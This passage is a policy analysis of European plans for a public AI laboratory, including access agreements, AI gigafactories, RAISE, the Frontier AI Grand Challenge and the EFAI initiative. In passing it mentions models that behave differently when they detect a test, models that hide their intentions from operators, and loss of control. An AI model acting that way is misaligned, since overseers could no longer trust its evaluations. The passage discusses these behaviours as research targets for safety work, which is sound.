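Remote use would be enough to find out whether the behaviour changes, though probably not why. To learn why, the researchers could start with an older model's weights, as Ho and colleagues suggest for interpretability work in general. They would still need the newest model eventually, because a method that works on an older model may fail on a newer one. Companies might refuse to provide it, so the facility could reassure them by restricting membership, dividing information among staff so that few people saw everything, and reviewing projects internally before granting access. Each precaution would make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

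The facility would also need its own chips. Running a large model thousands of times is expensive, and so is training smaller models with a deliberate fault, which is a good way to test whether a detection method works. This work would still take far less compute than a frontier training run.

Staff are harder to find because the people best able to do this work are often employed by the companies. Hiring them could also leave fewer safety experts where the dangerous models are built. Ho and colleagues took this objection seriously, since safety researchers may also understand a system better when they work beside the people who made it. They suggested giving company researchers second appointments or advisory roles at the project. That helps with expertise, but the facility would need a rule against people judging the models of a company that still employs them.

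A facility that only did safety research would also depend on the company to use its results. If the staff found a training method that made the model behave the same way whether or not it detected a test, the company might gladly adopt it, or might decline if the method delayed a release or made the model less useful. The facility could publish its findings, provided its agreement did not let the company block them. If the company still declined, the facility would need a regulator to require the method or large customers to insist on it.

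CERN is a poor model for getting companies to adopt a facility's safety work, because its discoveries don't depend on companies adopting them. Chatham House points out that CERN has focused on fundamental science rather than on technical standards or benchmarks. Ho and colleagues gave standard-setting to a separate international organisation, though they feared it would be too slow. Without a link to a body that can impose requirements, a safety facility would mostly be giving advice. In Europe, the obvious partner would be the Commission's AI Office, which could require tests that the facility developed and use its legal authority to get access that a company would not grant voluntarily.

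### Buying access instead of building

Dependence on other people's models became a practical problem for Europe in 2026. In April, Anthropic gave Mythos, a model with unusual abilities in cyberattack and defence, first to selected American partners so they could prepare. *Evropa a špičková AI* (Nič, 2026) recounts that the EU's cybersecurity agency needed months of negotiation to get even a promise of access. On 12 June, the American government temporarily restricted foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most capable models, and the company switched them off for all its customers.

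In September, a group of economists, politicians and AI researchers proposed a response in *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe*. Monika Schnitzer, who chairs Germany's council of economic experts, convened the group. Its contributors include Bengio and Margrethe Vestager, who as a commissioner had asked for the scientific advice that led to EDIRAS. The contributors need not agree with everything in the strategy.

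Schnitzer's group considered guaranteed access to frontier AI essential, whether the models were foreign or European. In *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), they concentrated on foreign models "because of the extremely high costs of a successful European frontier AI project". According to Nič, they estimated that a serious attempt to catch up would cost about €800 billion in its first three years, and thought a half-hearted attempt would probably be the worst choice. In 2023, LAION wanted $5 billion for a facility to match GPT-4.

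The strategy's main proposal is to offer companies land, grid connections and electricity for data centres, which they urgently need places to build. In return, a company would guarantee European customers the same access as customers in its home country, including to restricted programmes like the one for Mythos. If it broke the contract, it would lose its favourable power supply and, in extreme cases, its chips. According to *Rechenleistung, Resilienz, Souveränität*, the strategy also aims for Europe to have 15% of the world's AI data-centre capacity by 2030. Nič puts the EU's current share of AI computing power at just under 5%. Schnitzer estimated the investment needed at about €1.3 trillion, too much for European companies alone.

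This could suit a safety-only facility, since the same bargain could include access for researchers. But the guarantee Nič describes is for customers, who normally use models remotely and don't receive the weights. European negotiators would have to ask for deeper access separately, and companies would want something in return. The contracts also offer limited protection against a repeat of what happened in June, because a company cannot ignore its own government to honour an agreement with France or Poland.

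Schnitzer's group took safety more seriously than most advocates of a European laboratory. It named loss of control over AI systems as a threat, alongside cyber and biological attacks. According to medianet's *Experten legen Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb vor* (2026), the group made more than 40 recommendations, including bringing frontier AI expertise into the European institutions and making Europe the world leader in testing and safety technology. A laboratory that tests foreign models would fit this strategy much better than one that tries to build better models.

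Opponents think Europe would give up too much for access to American models. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, objects to the assumption that Europe should give almost anything for this access, including energy and permits. According to The Innovator's *Focus On AI*, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, warns that access agreements can arrive as "gifts" and gradually weaken a country's ability to decide for itself. This dependence also matters for safety, because a government that relies on a company's goodwill may be slow to publish bad news about the company's models.

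European technology companies were having a similar argument about business. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, called giving up on European frontier models a basic mistake, while Max Junestrand of the Swedish legal software company Legora thought a competitive European laboratory was unrealistic. Each was also defending his own business, since Mistral sells models and Legora builds on other companies' models. KIberblick's *Mistral-Chef* (2026) describes Commission President Ursula von der Leyen as leaning towards using AI rather than building the best models.

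CFG continued to want a laboratory that would both research safety and build frontier models. Its *Frontier AI Initiative* proposes that Europe and like-minded countries pool their resources "to invent truly reliable models operating at the scale of frontier models". Other campaigners for new institutions gave safety less prominence. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution*, an open letter of October 2026 signed by 27 entrepreneurs and 27 scientists, sets out five priorities. One is "flagship institutions" for European talent, but none of the five headings mentions safety.

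In December, European governments decided to set up a frontier AI research laboratory with the private sector. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* puts the initial funding at over €1 billion. If the laboratory tries to match the leading American companies, the project looks like the half-hearted attempt that Schnitzer's group warned about. That warning applies less if the laboratory studies problems those companies neglect.

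### What a frontier laboratory would add

If a European facility owned a frontier model, its researchers would have access that no foreign government could switch off, and they could follow the model from the first day of training. They could save copies at every stage and find out when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Experts the European Commission consulted in 2026 concluded that models behind the frontier are an imperfect substitute for the best ones, according to its *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings*.

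However, studying a European model could not reveal the particular faults of an American or Chinese one, because companies train their models on different data with different methods. Europeans would probably go on using foreign models, so the facility would still need agreements for access to them, though it would be in a stronger position to negotiate. Its own model would be most useful for developing general safety methods.

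CFG's *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* argues that a public laboratory could quickly overtake industry because leading companies invest far more in capability than in safety. This is plausible if "overtake" refers to safety research, because a public laboratory does not need to release a product before its competitors do and can spend years on a method that makes no money.

A publicly funded laboratory would still face pressure to move quickly. Ministers who have spent billions on it will want to show voters a successful model, possibly before an election. The 54 entrepreneurs and scientists called their fifth priority "A Strategy to Compete and Win". CFG's own design would let the laboratory earn money from licences, which could give it a commercial reason to avoid delays.

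**Public control.** *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023) argues that governments should provide AI models themselves, because regulation leaves private companies in charge of them. A public owner can decide what a model is for and whom it serves, whereas a regulator can usually only forbid things. But the paper's suggestions include library-like organisations that help people use a variety of models, and these would not have to train frontier models. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Public AI Policy Brief* also favours AI as public infrastructure, but it defines sovereignty as resilience, which does not require Europe to build everything itself. The argument for public control therefore supports public provision in general more strongly than it supports a frontier laboratory.

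### Racing, know-how and crowding out

A public frontier laboratory would be one more competitor. If it came close to the leading companies, they would have another reason to cut short their tests, and European governments would find it hard to delay their own model while others moved ahead. In September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies backed slower development, a spokesman for Germany's digital minister said the ministry did not consider a halt in Europe viable, medianet reports.

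Advocates of building frontier models usually answer that the race will continue with or without Europe. Jo Caudron, who writes about technology and geopolitics, calls this "nonsense". He argues in *Why Europe must step out of this AI race* that no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order, and that Europe should instead run a "marathon" to make the best use of AI. His argument covers deliberate use by states, but not accidents or a criminal group with a stolen model. However, these dangers are hardly reasons to add another frontier developer, unless that developer makes the others more careful.

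LAION's assumption that the alternative to racing is secret development is also doubtful. Ho and colleagues note that advanced AI needs so much computing power that large efforts may be fairly easy to track. That would make a slowdown easier to enforce than Schuhmann thought, at least while frontier training requires very large data centres.

A better reply to the racing objection is that Europe is too far behind to make the leading developers hurry. This is probably true for now, but it weakens the case for building frontier models. A laboratory that far behind would not discover dangerous capabilities before the leaders did, so it could not give much warning. It could still usefully test safety methods at a large scale.

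Ho and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that a technologically strong and neutral coalition might calm a race by making it matter less which country fell behind. MAGIC, the Multinational AGI Consortium that Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed in 2023, is the most extreme of these proposals. It would be the only laboratory allowed to develop the most advanced AI, and its member states would ban such work everywhere else. This would end the race, but only if every country capable of racing joined or complied.

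A European facility that builds frontier models would also spread dangerous know-how, even if it did not change how fast anyone develops AI. More people would learn how to train a frontier model, and there would be another set of weights to steal. If the facility had the flow of visiting researchers that Hoos and Irgens admire at CERN, those researchers would take sensitive methods to many countries. Ho and colleagues add that a system strong enough to defend against dangerous AI would probably be dangerous itself, since its developers would have to base it on a highly capable general-purpose model. For example, if a model can find weaknesses in a power grid for engineers to repair, an attacker could use it to find the same weaknesses.

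They propose controls on the organisation, which would need a clear mandate and strict limits on moving the weights, and might have to exclude states likely to use the technology for non-peaceful purposes. By building frontier models, its experts could get a head start on threats that other AI systems would pose later. The delay over Mythos shows that this advantage is real, because organisations with early access had time to prepare while the EU's agency had to ask for access. Whether the advantage justifies the risk depends largely on security. A safety-only facility would need equally good protection if it held companies' newest weights, so it would avoid this problem only if it limited itself to remote use and older models.

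Capability work could also crowd out safety work. A frontier training run has a deadline, needs nearly all the chips at once and attracts the most ambitious engineers, while a safety project can usually be postponed. OpenAI publicly promised computing power to its Superalignment team and broke that promise, which suggests that a public commitment is not enough to protect safety research.

Ho and colleagues reply in part that their Frontier AI Collaborative would probably do safety research anyway and "could easily absorb additional resourcing to become a world-leading Safety Project". Its safety researchers would work beside the model developers, whereas the Safety Project risks losing that contact. CFG's quota for foundational work might not benefit these researchers. A separate safety budget, with its own chips and a director whom the head of model development could not overrule, would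 protect them better, but it would not stop the best people from preferring to work on the flagship model.

As a compromise, a European facility could train models somewhat behind the frontier, which would be large enough to test safety methods but less dangerous if stolen or leaked. It could negotiate access to the newest foreign models for final checks. This would cost much less than catching up with the frontier, but may be harder to fund because it would bring politicians less prestige.

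### Open models and security

LAION's case for openness is strongest where outsiders would otherwise have to trust a company. Someone investigating whether an open model learned to give dangerous medical advice can search the training data for the source, change the weights and see whether the advice improves. Small companies and public bodies could also adapt an open model without sending their data to a foreign supplier. After the petition, LAION organised the *Open letter to EU Parliament* about the draft AI Act, arguing that open-source research and development is "essential to safely develop, study, and deploy large AI models in Europe".

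The objection to open weights is that they help people who want to cause harm as much as those who want to prevent it. Malicious users can remove a model's safeguards by training it further, and nobody can withdraw copies that have already been downloaded. One commenter on LAION's petition page went further, writing that continued capability work was "catastrophic" because AI might end in disaster. In that commenter's view, releasing GPT-4-class models would be harmful even if nobody misused them, because it would help others build stronger ones.

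Experience since 2023 does not settle this. Developers have released many capable open models, and researchers have learned a lot from them. The harm from these models has been mostly tolerable, but that is little evidence about the harm a stronger model could do if it can find new ways into critical computer systems. A facility could also be partly open, publishing its training methods and test results but giving only approved researchers access to the weights, as EDIRAS could have done. This would preserve much of the scientific benefit, though not the independence that LAION wanted for small companies.

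LAION's *A Call to Protect Open-Source AI in Europe* proposes public supercomputers where researchers could study open models "under controlled conditions with public oversight", with legal requirements proportionate to each model's risk. But if anyone can download the same models, the facility's controls would make only its own experiments safer.

The petition's comparison with biological laboratories supports a stricter rule than the petition proposes. High-security laboratories contain dangerous organisms and restrict who can receive samples. LAION could likewise have proposed that its safety laboratories test each finished model and withhold any that was too dangerous to publish. Schuhmann and colleagues asked the laboratories to design countermeasures but gave them no authority over what the rest of the facility released.

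## What the EU funded instead, 2020 to 2026

European governments did not pay for a joint AI laboratory of the kind these proposals describe until the European Future AI Initiative of December 2026. The EU did support parts of the idea. It paid for networks of researchers and time on public supercomputers and, most recently, promised to rent chips in commercial data centres.

### From a lighthouse to networks

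The Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020 said that Europe needed a "lighthouse centre" of research and expertise to coordinate scattered efforts and attract money and talent, but gave it neither a site nor a budget. Later that year the Commission began funding four networks of excellence, including ELLIS's, with about €50 million. These networks pay existing laboratories to do joint research, exchange staff and train doctoral students. They coordinate research without a central site or a large shared computer. They also supported some safety research. One of the four, TAILOR, worked on the foundations of trustworthy AI, and a later network, ELSA, focused entirely on secure and safe AI, including robustness and human oversight. But ELSA's members are university and institute groups that don't train frontier models, so they can study such models only as far as the developers allow.

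### A research council becomes a data-centre fund

Von der Leyen revived the idea of a central institution in July 2024. Her political guidelines for a second term promised a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The council would decide what research to do. The guidelines also promised more supercomputing capacity for AI, which start-ups and industry would use for their own purposes.

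By February 2025 the CERN comparison had moved from the first promise to the second. At the AI summit in Paris, von der Leyen announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. It included a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, a partnership she called "akin to a CERN for AI". She argued that all scientists and companies, not only the biggest, should be able to develop very large models.

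InvestAI is comparable to CERN in the cost of its machines, but CERN's members own their accelerators and decide together which programmes to run on them. InvestAI has no shared research programme, which is where a commitment to safety research would have had to go. A research council could have set aside a tenth of its grants for work on loss of control, which an investment fund for data centres cannot do because it awards no grants.

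In September 2025 von der Leyen told the European Parliament that the EU was "massively investing" in gigafactories and that companies' response had been "overwhelming". Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) quotes the speech and asks what had become of the plan a year later.

### What the gigafactory call promises

EuroHPC gained the legal power to support gigafactories in January 2026 and opened bidding on 30 July. Consortia of companies, investors and public bodies can bid to build up to seven sites. Eighteen member states had signed an agreement to buy computing time jointly, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories*.

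The headline figure for AI gigafactories is €30 billion. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), up to €10 billion would come from the EU and national governments, and the Commission expects another €20 billion from private investors. But Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has secured only about €1 billion, which member states are expected to match. That would bring the public money to about €2 billion, a fifteenth of the headline figure.

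EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) set out the amounts for each site, counting chips as equivalents of Nvidia's H100:

| | Medium site (four planned) | Large site (three planned) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chips at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum chips after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Firm EU money | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money, if the next budget allows | up to €400 million | up to €800 million |

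JUPITER in Germany, the most powerful of the existing public AI machines, has the equivalent of about 24,000 H100s. Even the smallest gigafactory would have slightly more than that when it opened.

Under the call, public bodies commit only to buying computing time, and none of the EU money is a grant for construction. Open Future notes that the law would also have let public bodies contribute directly. A consortium that wins the contract for a medium site must raise the money, buy the chips and open within 18 months. The EU starts paying only after the site opens. It pays on average €20 million a year for five years, and one or more participating states pay at least the same amount. In return, public users get a share of the machine. EuroHPC JU estimates the cost of a gigafactory at €4–5 billion or more and describes the public role as that of an "anchor customer", whose guaranteed purchases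 make it easier to borrow the rest.

The EU can contribute at most 17% of what a consortium spends on computing equipment. To receive the full €1 billion planned for a large site, a consortium would have to spend about €5.9 billion on equipment alone. This limit keeps taxpayers from paying for most of a private business, but leaves them with little say in what the business does.

One clause comes close to offering the shared machine that the CERN comparison suggests. If a public authority needs a very large block of chips at once, for example to train a foundation model, the operator should provide it as a single allocation, but only "on a best-efforts basis" and at a time both sides agree on. A publicly funded laboratory that relied on gigafactories might therefore have to wait for a gap between commercial customers.

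Bidders appeared more slowly than the 2025 speech implied. On 22 October 2026, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no offers. Companies preparing a bid worth billions have no reason to submit it three weeks early, so the lack of offers is weak evidence of failure. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) later extended the deadline for medium sites to 4 February 2027 so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit their money. The deadline for large sites stayed at 3 December.

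EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected date for choosing winners, with the sites expected to open within 18 months. On that schedule, researchers would get their first computing hours in the second half of 2028, four years after von der Leyen promised a research council. The medium sites will probably take longer.

### What the tender means by trustworthiness

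The specifications call a gigafactory "a facility of secure and trustworthy AI", and bidders earn points for trustworthiness. The measures they must describe under that heading all protect customers' data and models from outsiders: an information security system, encryption, encryption key management, secure areas for sensitive work, and a plan for replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break. A laboratory with dangerous model weights would need most of these measures, but they do not address dangers from a customer's own model.

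Even this narrow kind of trustworthiness adds little to the score. It shares one criterion with user support and other services, worth 15 of the 100 technical points. Technical quality makes up 40% of the score in the first part of the evaluation, so the whole criterion is worth 6%. Another criterion, worth 12%, mainly covers Europe's strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty.

The specifications use "safety" in roughly the relevant sense when they describe the services, which come in three layers. The first gives experts direct use of the chips, the second adds tools for developing models, and the third offers finished models to public administrations and small companies. The third layer includes "AI guardrails for safety and compliance" and tools for checking that a system complies with the AI Act. A guardrail is typically software that screens a model's inputs and outputs. It could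 stop a town council's chatbot from giving out personal data, for example. A developer who trains a new model in the first or second layer does not have to use guardrails.

EuroHPC does not reserve a share of the public's computing time for safety research. The specifications divide this time by layer, 50/50 at medium sites and 60/40 at large ones, and leave its purpose open. Even a small reservation could be useful. If a GPU cost €2.50 an hour, the €200 million of firm public money for a medium site would buy 80 million GPU-hours over five years, and 5% of that would give safety researchers 4 million. The EU and the participating states could still reserve time without changing the contracts, since they will decide who uses the time they have bought.

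Each site must screen everyone who asks for access, including the customers of any cloud company that rents part of it. The consortium designs the screening, and the Commission and the governments paying for the site monitor it through a Public Governance Body. Any agreement with a foreign customer that might threaten the EU's security or strategic interests needs the body's approval, as does any major change in the site's ownership or purpose. The body can also suggest further checks on users.

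This is more oversight than an ordinary data centre has, and it might keep a hostile government's front company away from the chips. But the body's powers depend on who the customer is and who owns the site, not on what a model can do. A European biology group would not need the body's approval to train a model on virus proteins, because it is not a foreign customer. Such a project would have tested the science advisers' institute. A careful consortium could review these projects anyway, but the specifications give it little reason to, and every refusal would cost the site revenue.

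Sites must also comply with the AI Act, but the Act places its main duties on those who develop or use AI systems, and a company that rents out computers usually does neither. A developer could therefore train a model with dangerous abilities at a gigafactory while the operator met all its own obligations. The European AI Office would then have to deal with the developer, as it would if the model had been trained outside the EU and was on sale in Europe.

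The sovereignty rules have a similar gap. Big foreign cloud companies can be anchor customers and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it, without meeting all of the site's sovereignty conditions. The chips will be American too (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*). Bidders are encouraged, but not required, to consider European chips for the second phase. The cloud customers matter more for safety than the chips do, because an operator that lets a cloud company run its own section of the site will know very little about the training runs inside it.

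### RAISE

The research half of von der Leyen's promise became RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Commission presented it in October 2025 and began a pilot the next month with €107 million from Horizon Europe. RAISE is a "virtual" institute with no central laboratory. It coordinates money, computing time, data and training from different programmes. It closely resembles the distributed institute that the Chief Scientific Advisors recommended and is very different from von der Leyen's council.

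RAISE has two pillars. "AI in science" helps researchers in other disciplines use AI, which was the advisers' main concern. "Science for AI" supports research on AI itself, and the Commission singles out safe and secure frontier AI within it. Apart from ELSA, this is probably the clearest recognition of AI safety research in any EU programme that grew out of the CERN idea.

However, the description names "safe and secure frontier AI" as a subject without setting its share of the €107 million or making anyone responsible for defending that share. The phrase can also cover work that mainly makes models better, as can the Centre for Future Generations' quota for foundational research. If evaluators don't distinguish such work from safety research, a team that studies whether models hide their intentions from their operators will often lose to one that makes models more accurate.

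The Commission planned to spend €58 million of the pilot on networks of excellence and doctoral networks. More than half of the money for the successor to the AI Research Council would therefore go through much the same kind of instrument that replaced the lighthouse centre in 2020. Such networks suit doctoral training and joint papers, but they are a poor way to run a team of forty engineers who need to test the same large model for two years.

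The Commission set aside another €600 million from Horizon Europe for computing power, partly to give researchers access to the gigafactories, so any further delay in the tender will affect RAISE's users. Companies and foundations also pledged support in October 2026. A company could help safety researchers most by giving them deep access to its newest models, since RAISE has none of its own to offer.

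### The Frontier AI Grand Challenge

In February 2026 the Commission chose a particular model to support, which the gigafactory programme avoids doing. It did so through the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition whose single winner would get up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity for a year. The European Commission's *Turning strategy into action* (2026) asks for a general-purpose model that outperforms the best existing systems on a range of tasks. The model had to have at least 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.

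Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches "Frontier AI grand challenge"* (2026) gives the other conditions. A company based in the EU and under European control had to lead the project, and universities could join only as partners. Applicants needed experience building models with more than 100 billion parameters, which must have ruled out most of Europe's AI companies and nearly all its safety researchers. Applicants had two months to apply. The finished model had to comply fully with the AI Act and follow "open science" principles, which included publishing its weights and architecture.

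On 19 June the Commission announced that EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, had won. According to the Taiwanese news report *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘* (葉, 2026), the other members are two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, and the planned model will have about 500 billion parameters and be released in 2027. The model will work in all 24 official EU languages. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, thinks that Europe has the skills and equipment but needs more investment, and that it will be hard to persuade European companies to use European models.

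In one respect this is closer to CERN than the gigafactories are. A panel picks an outside team over its rivals to use a public machine, and everyone can have the result. But the arrangement is temporary, since the computing time runs out after a year and no public body keeps the team together or owns the next model.

EUROPA is unlikely to be a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world. The number of parameters is a poor measure of ability, particularly in the modular designs that the Commission encouraged, which use only some of their parameters for each word. Meta had already released an open model with 405 billion parameters in July 2024. The prize of 2.5% of EuroHPC's computing capacity is also small. If EuroHPC's machines together had twice JUPITER's capacity, the prize would be about 1,200 H100-equivalents, or 10.5 million GPU-hours in a year. The smallest gigafactory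 would have twenty times as many chips when it opened.

#### The openness condition

CORDIS, the EU's research information service, describes an earlier and smaller competition, the Large AI Grand Challenge. Its winners had to train a model with at least 30 billion parameters, then either release it under an open licence for non-commercial use or publish their research findings. The 2026 rules removed the second option while requiring a model more than ten times as large. If a team in the earlier competition had found that its model was dangerous, it could have kept the weights private and published a paper. EUROPA's members made their promise to publish the weights before they had trained the model, when no one could know what it would be able to do.

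The openness rule is probably reasonable for a model somewhat behind the frontier, because an attacker could already download something about as good from a Chinese developer. But the Commission asked for a model that would beat the best in the world, and its rule should have suited that outcome too. A sentence letting the winner delay publication if tests showed a serious risk would have been enough. The Centre for Future Generations' blueprint already had such an exception.

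#### What the AI Act would add

The remaining safeguard is the AI Act, which matters much more here than at a gigafactory because Domyn and its partners are developing the model themselves. The developer's duties depend largely on how much computation is used in training. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. The code of practice that developers can use to meet these duties lists loss of control among the risks to examine. An open licence does not exempt a model above the threshold.

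EUROPA could fall above or below the threshold of 10^25 operations. If each H100-equivalent did 400 trillion useful operations a second, 10.5 million GPU-hours would produce about 1.5 × 10^25 operations. If EuroHPC's total were no larger than JUPITER alone, the result would be about 0.8 × 10^25. The consortium will also spend some of its hours on experiments and failed runs. The requirement of "full alignment" with the AI Act may therefore include systematic testing for catastrophic risks, or it may mostly mean documentation and respect for copyright. The Commission could have removed the doubt by requiring the tests regardless of the amount of computation.

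As regulator, the European Commission could restrict a model that proved too dangerous, but it is also the sponsor that selected EUROPA. Its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, has said the model will show that "we can match the best". The Commission's announcement, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026), gives languages, openness and Europe's autonomy as the reasons for the project. It mentions no safety tests, safety team or computing time reserved for safety work. Domyn and its partners can decide to do such work, but it would use computing time that they also need to finish the model.

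### Germany's competition

Germany's federal agency for disruptive innovation, SPRIND, is spending €125 million on its own competition for new frontier AI laboratories, more than the whole RAISE pilot. SPRIND funds several teams and reduces their number in stages, so it does not have to pick one winner at the start. Three teams will reach the nine-month final stage and receive €15.5 million each, according to Silicon Forward's *Europe's €125M Frontier AI Challenge*. SPRIND then hopes to help each laboratory raise up to €1 billion from private investors.

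SPRIND's competition could support more original research than the Grand Challenge, because several teams can try different methods and the weaker ones drop out before they have cost much. It also gives founders a strong reason to produce something impressive within a few months, because a careful study of how the system might fail would probably do less to attract a billion euros. The teams keep all their shares, which makes the competition attractive to founders, but SPRIND will have no shareholder's vote if a laboratory it helped to create later wants to release a model that worries the government.

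## The European Future AI Initiative of December 2026

On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Poland and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) in Paris. They want to build a non-profit laboratory with its own researchers, a large supply of computing power and five years of support. No earlier EU programme offered all of this. RAISE has no laboratory, the gigafactories have no shared research programme, and the Frontier AI Grand Challenge provides computing time for only a year.

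Much of EFAI is still a plan. The countries have yet to set up the legal body that will run it, and Telecompaper reports that operations are expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

### From "frontier" to "future"

The Commission first announced a European Frontier AI Initiative in October 2025 in its Apply AI Strategy, a plan to get more businesses and public bodies to use AI. In November, France and Germany joined the Commission in promising the "best funded non-profit Frontier AI initiative in the world", as quoted in CFG's commentary on the announcement. Researchers would get competitive salaries, scientific freedom, efficient computers and unusual data. Other member states, foreign partners, investors and philanthropists could take part. The initiative would develop promising projects until private investors were ready to take them over.

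The three partners planned to launch in the first quarter of 2026 but missed that date by about eight months. In the meantime, the number of governments grew from two to seven, which may explain some of the delay. The name also changed from "Frontier" to "Future", which suits a laboratory that does not have to match the best existing models. The political aim stayed much the same. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) presents EFAI to Polish readers as an attempt to stop relying on American and Chinese technology.

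### What the expert forum recommended

In April 2026 the European Commission's AI Office held the first meeting of an expert forum meant to inform the initiative. Its members came from AI developers, other industries, investment firms, universities and think tanks, alongside officials from the Commission and the member states. In July the Commission published a summary of the views of more than 100 experts, without adopting them as its own position.

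The experts pointed out that private investment drives frontier AI and concluded that Europe should start by making itself a better place to invest, not by building a public laboratory. They considered computing infrastructure and the energy to run it the most urgent needs for the next two years. They said developers also needed capital to grow, clearer copyright and data protection rules for training data, and help attracting and keeping staff. Since the forum included developers and investors, some of its members stood to gain from these measures, though that does not make the advice wrong.

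Only some of the experts recommended that Europe also back a few risky projects with large potential benefits. These projects could use current methods, try alternatives or work on other parts of the technology. EFAI is a project of this kind, so it follows a secondary recommendation and can do little about electricity or copyright.

EFAI is also better suited to the period after 2030 than to the emergency the experts described. They thought the next one or two years could be decisive, but EFAI will start about a year after they met and is intended for long-term research.

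### Money from companies, computing time from governments

Companies are to provide most of EFAI's money, while governments provide computing time. According to the French presidency's press release, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the first stage is worth more than €1 billion. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years. They include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German retail group that owns Lidl, and AMD, an American chip designer that competes with Nvidia. The participating countries are planning to add 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running continuously.

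The computing time is probably worth more than the private money. Renting it at €2.50 per GPU-hour would cost €250 million a year, while the private partners' commitment averages €160 million a year. At the launch, governments were still only planning the computing time, which may be the lab's largest resource.

The private money would have to cover salaries and most other expenses, unless governments also contribute cash. If half of it went on staff, at an average cost of €250,000 a year each, EFAI could employ 320 people. That is enough for a serious research institute, but only about a tenth of the workforce assumed in the Centre for Future Generations' 2024 cost estimate.

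The initiative's funding is not enough to compete for long in building the largest models. CFG cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. CFG also estimates that the cost of developing such models grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a fixed annual budget that just covered one frontier model in its first year could pay for less than 1% of one in its fifth.

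The computing time may also be hard to combine. If each country contributes hours on its own supercomputer, EFAI can run many medium-sized experiments at once but will struggle to assemble enough chips in one place for a very large training run. This limit matters less for developing new methods, which researchers normally test on small models first.

### Research beyond large language models

The founders say EFAI will take on research that is too long-term for venture capital alone and needs more computing power and engineering than universities have. They describe this as going "beyond large language models", the systems behind chatbots, which learn mainly by predicting text. MLex's *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* lists the early priorities from the planning stage:

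- reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things out and receives a reward when it does well;
- agentic AI, which carries out tasks in many steps with little supervision;
- physical AI, which controls robots and other machines;
- world models, which predict how a situation will change.

World models differ most clearly from today's chatbots. Before pushing a cup, a robot with a good world model could predict whether the cup would slide or fall. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French press report, also gives models of the physical world as an example of the new designs EFAI will study. Yann LeCun, a French pioneer of machine learning, has long argued that systems trained mostly on text cannot learn enough about the physical world to plan well in it.

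He may be right about robots, but language models show little sign of having reached their limit. The experts who advised the AI Office found that in about three years frontier AI had gone from struggling with basic tasks to approaching the limits of what tests can measure. Reinforcement learning and agents are already central to how the leading companies improve their language models, so in half of its early programme EFAI would be working on the same problems as much richer competitors.

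The claim that venture capital will not pay for such research is also only partly true. LeCun left Meta in 2025 to found a start-up for world models, and Google DeepMind builds them too. EFAI could still contribute by publishing the kind of work that companies keep private, or by continuing with a method after investors have given up on it. These are stronger arguments for a public laboratory than the claim that nobody else is interested.

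### Who would control the lab

EFAI will be a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form in which member states hold most of the votes. The Centre for Future Generations had recommended a Joint Undertaking. The advantage of an EDIC is that seven willing countries can go ahead without waiting for the other twenty. The Commission has promised to speed up the approvals, according to the Élysée.

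The 2022 EU decision that created this legal form gives full decision-making power to an assembly of the members. The assembly appoints a director, who runs the consortium and represents it legally. The Commission takes part in the assembly without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities funded by EU programmes that it manages centrally. The Commission's power over EFAI will therefore depend on how much of the lab's work those programmes fund.

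The members' statutes must settle the consortium's official seat and the distribution of votes. Neither the seat nor the appointment of a director can be final until the consortium exists. The distribution of votes matters because the seven founders are very unequal. If each had one vote, as at CERN, Luxembourg would have as much say as Germany. If votes followed contributions, the two or three countries with the most computing time to offer could dominate.

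Schwarz Digits and AMD cannot outvote the governments, but a director who depends on private partners for most of the lab's cash will find it hard to ignore them. AMD would benefit from research that runs well on its chips, and Schwarz Digits sells cloud services. These interests may help a lab that wants an alternative to Nvidia, but they are also a reason to let scientists who work for neither company judge the projects.

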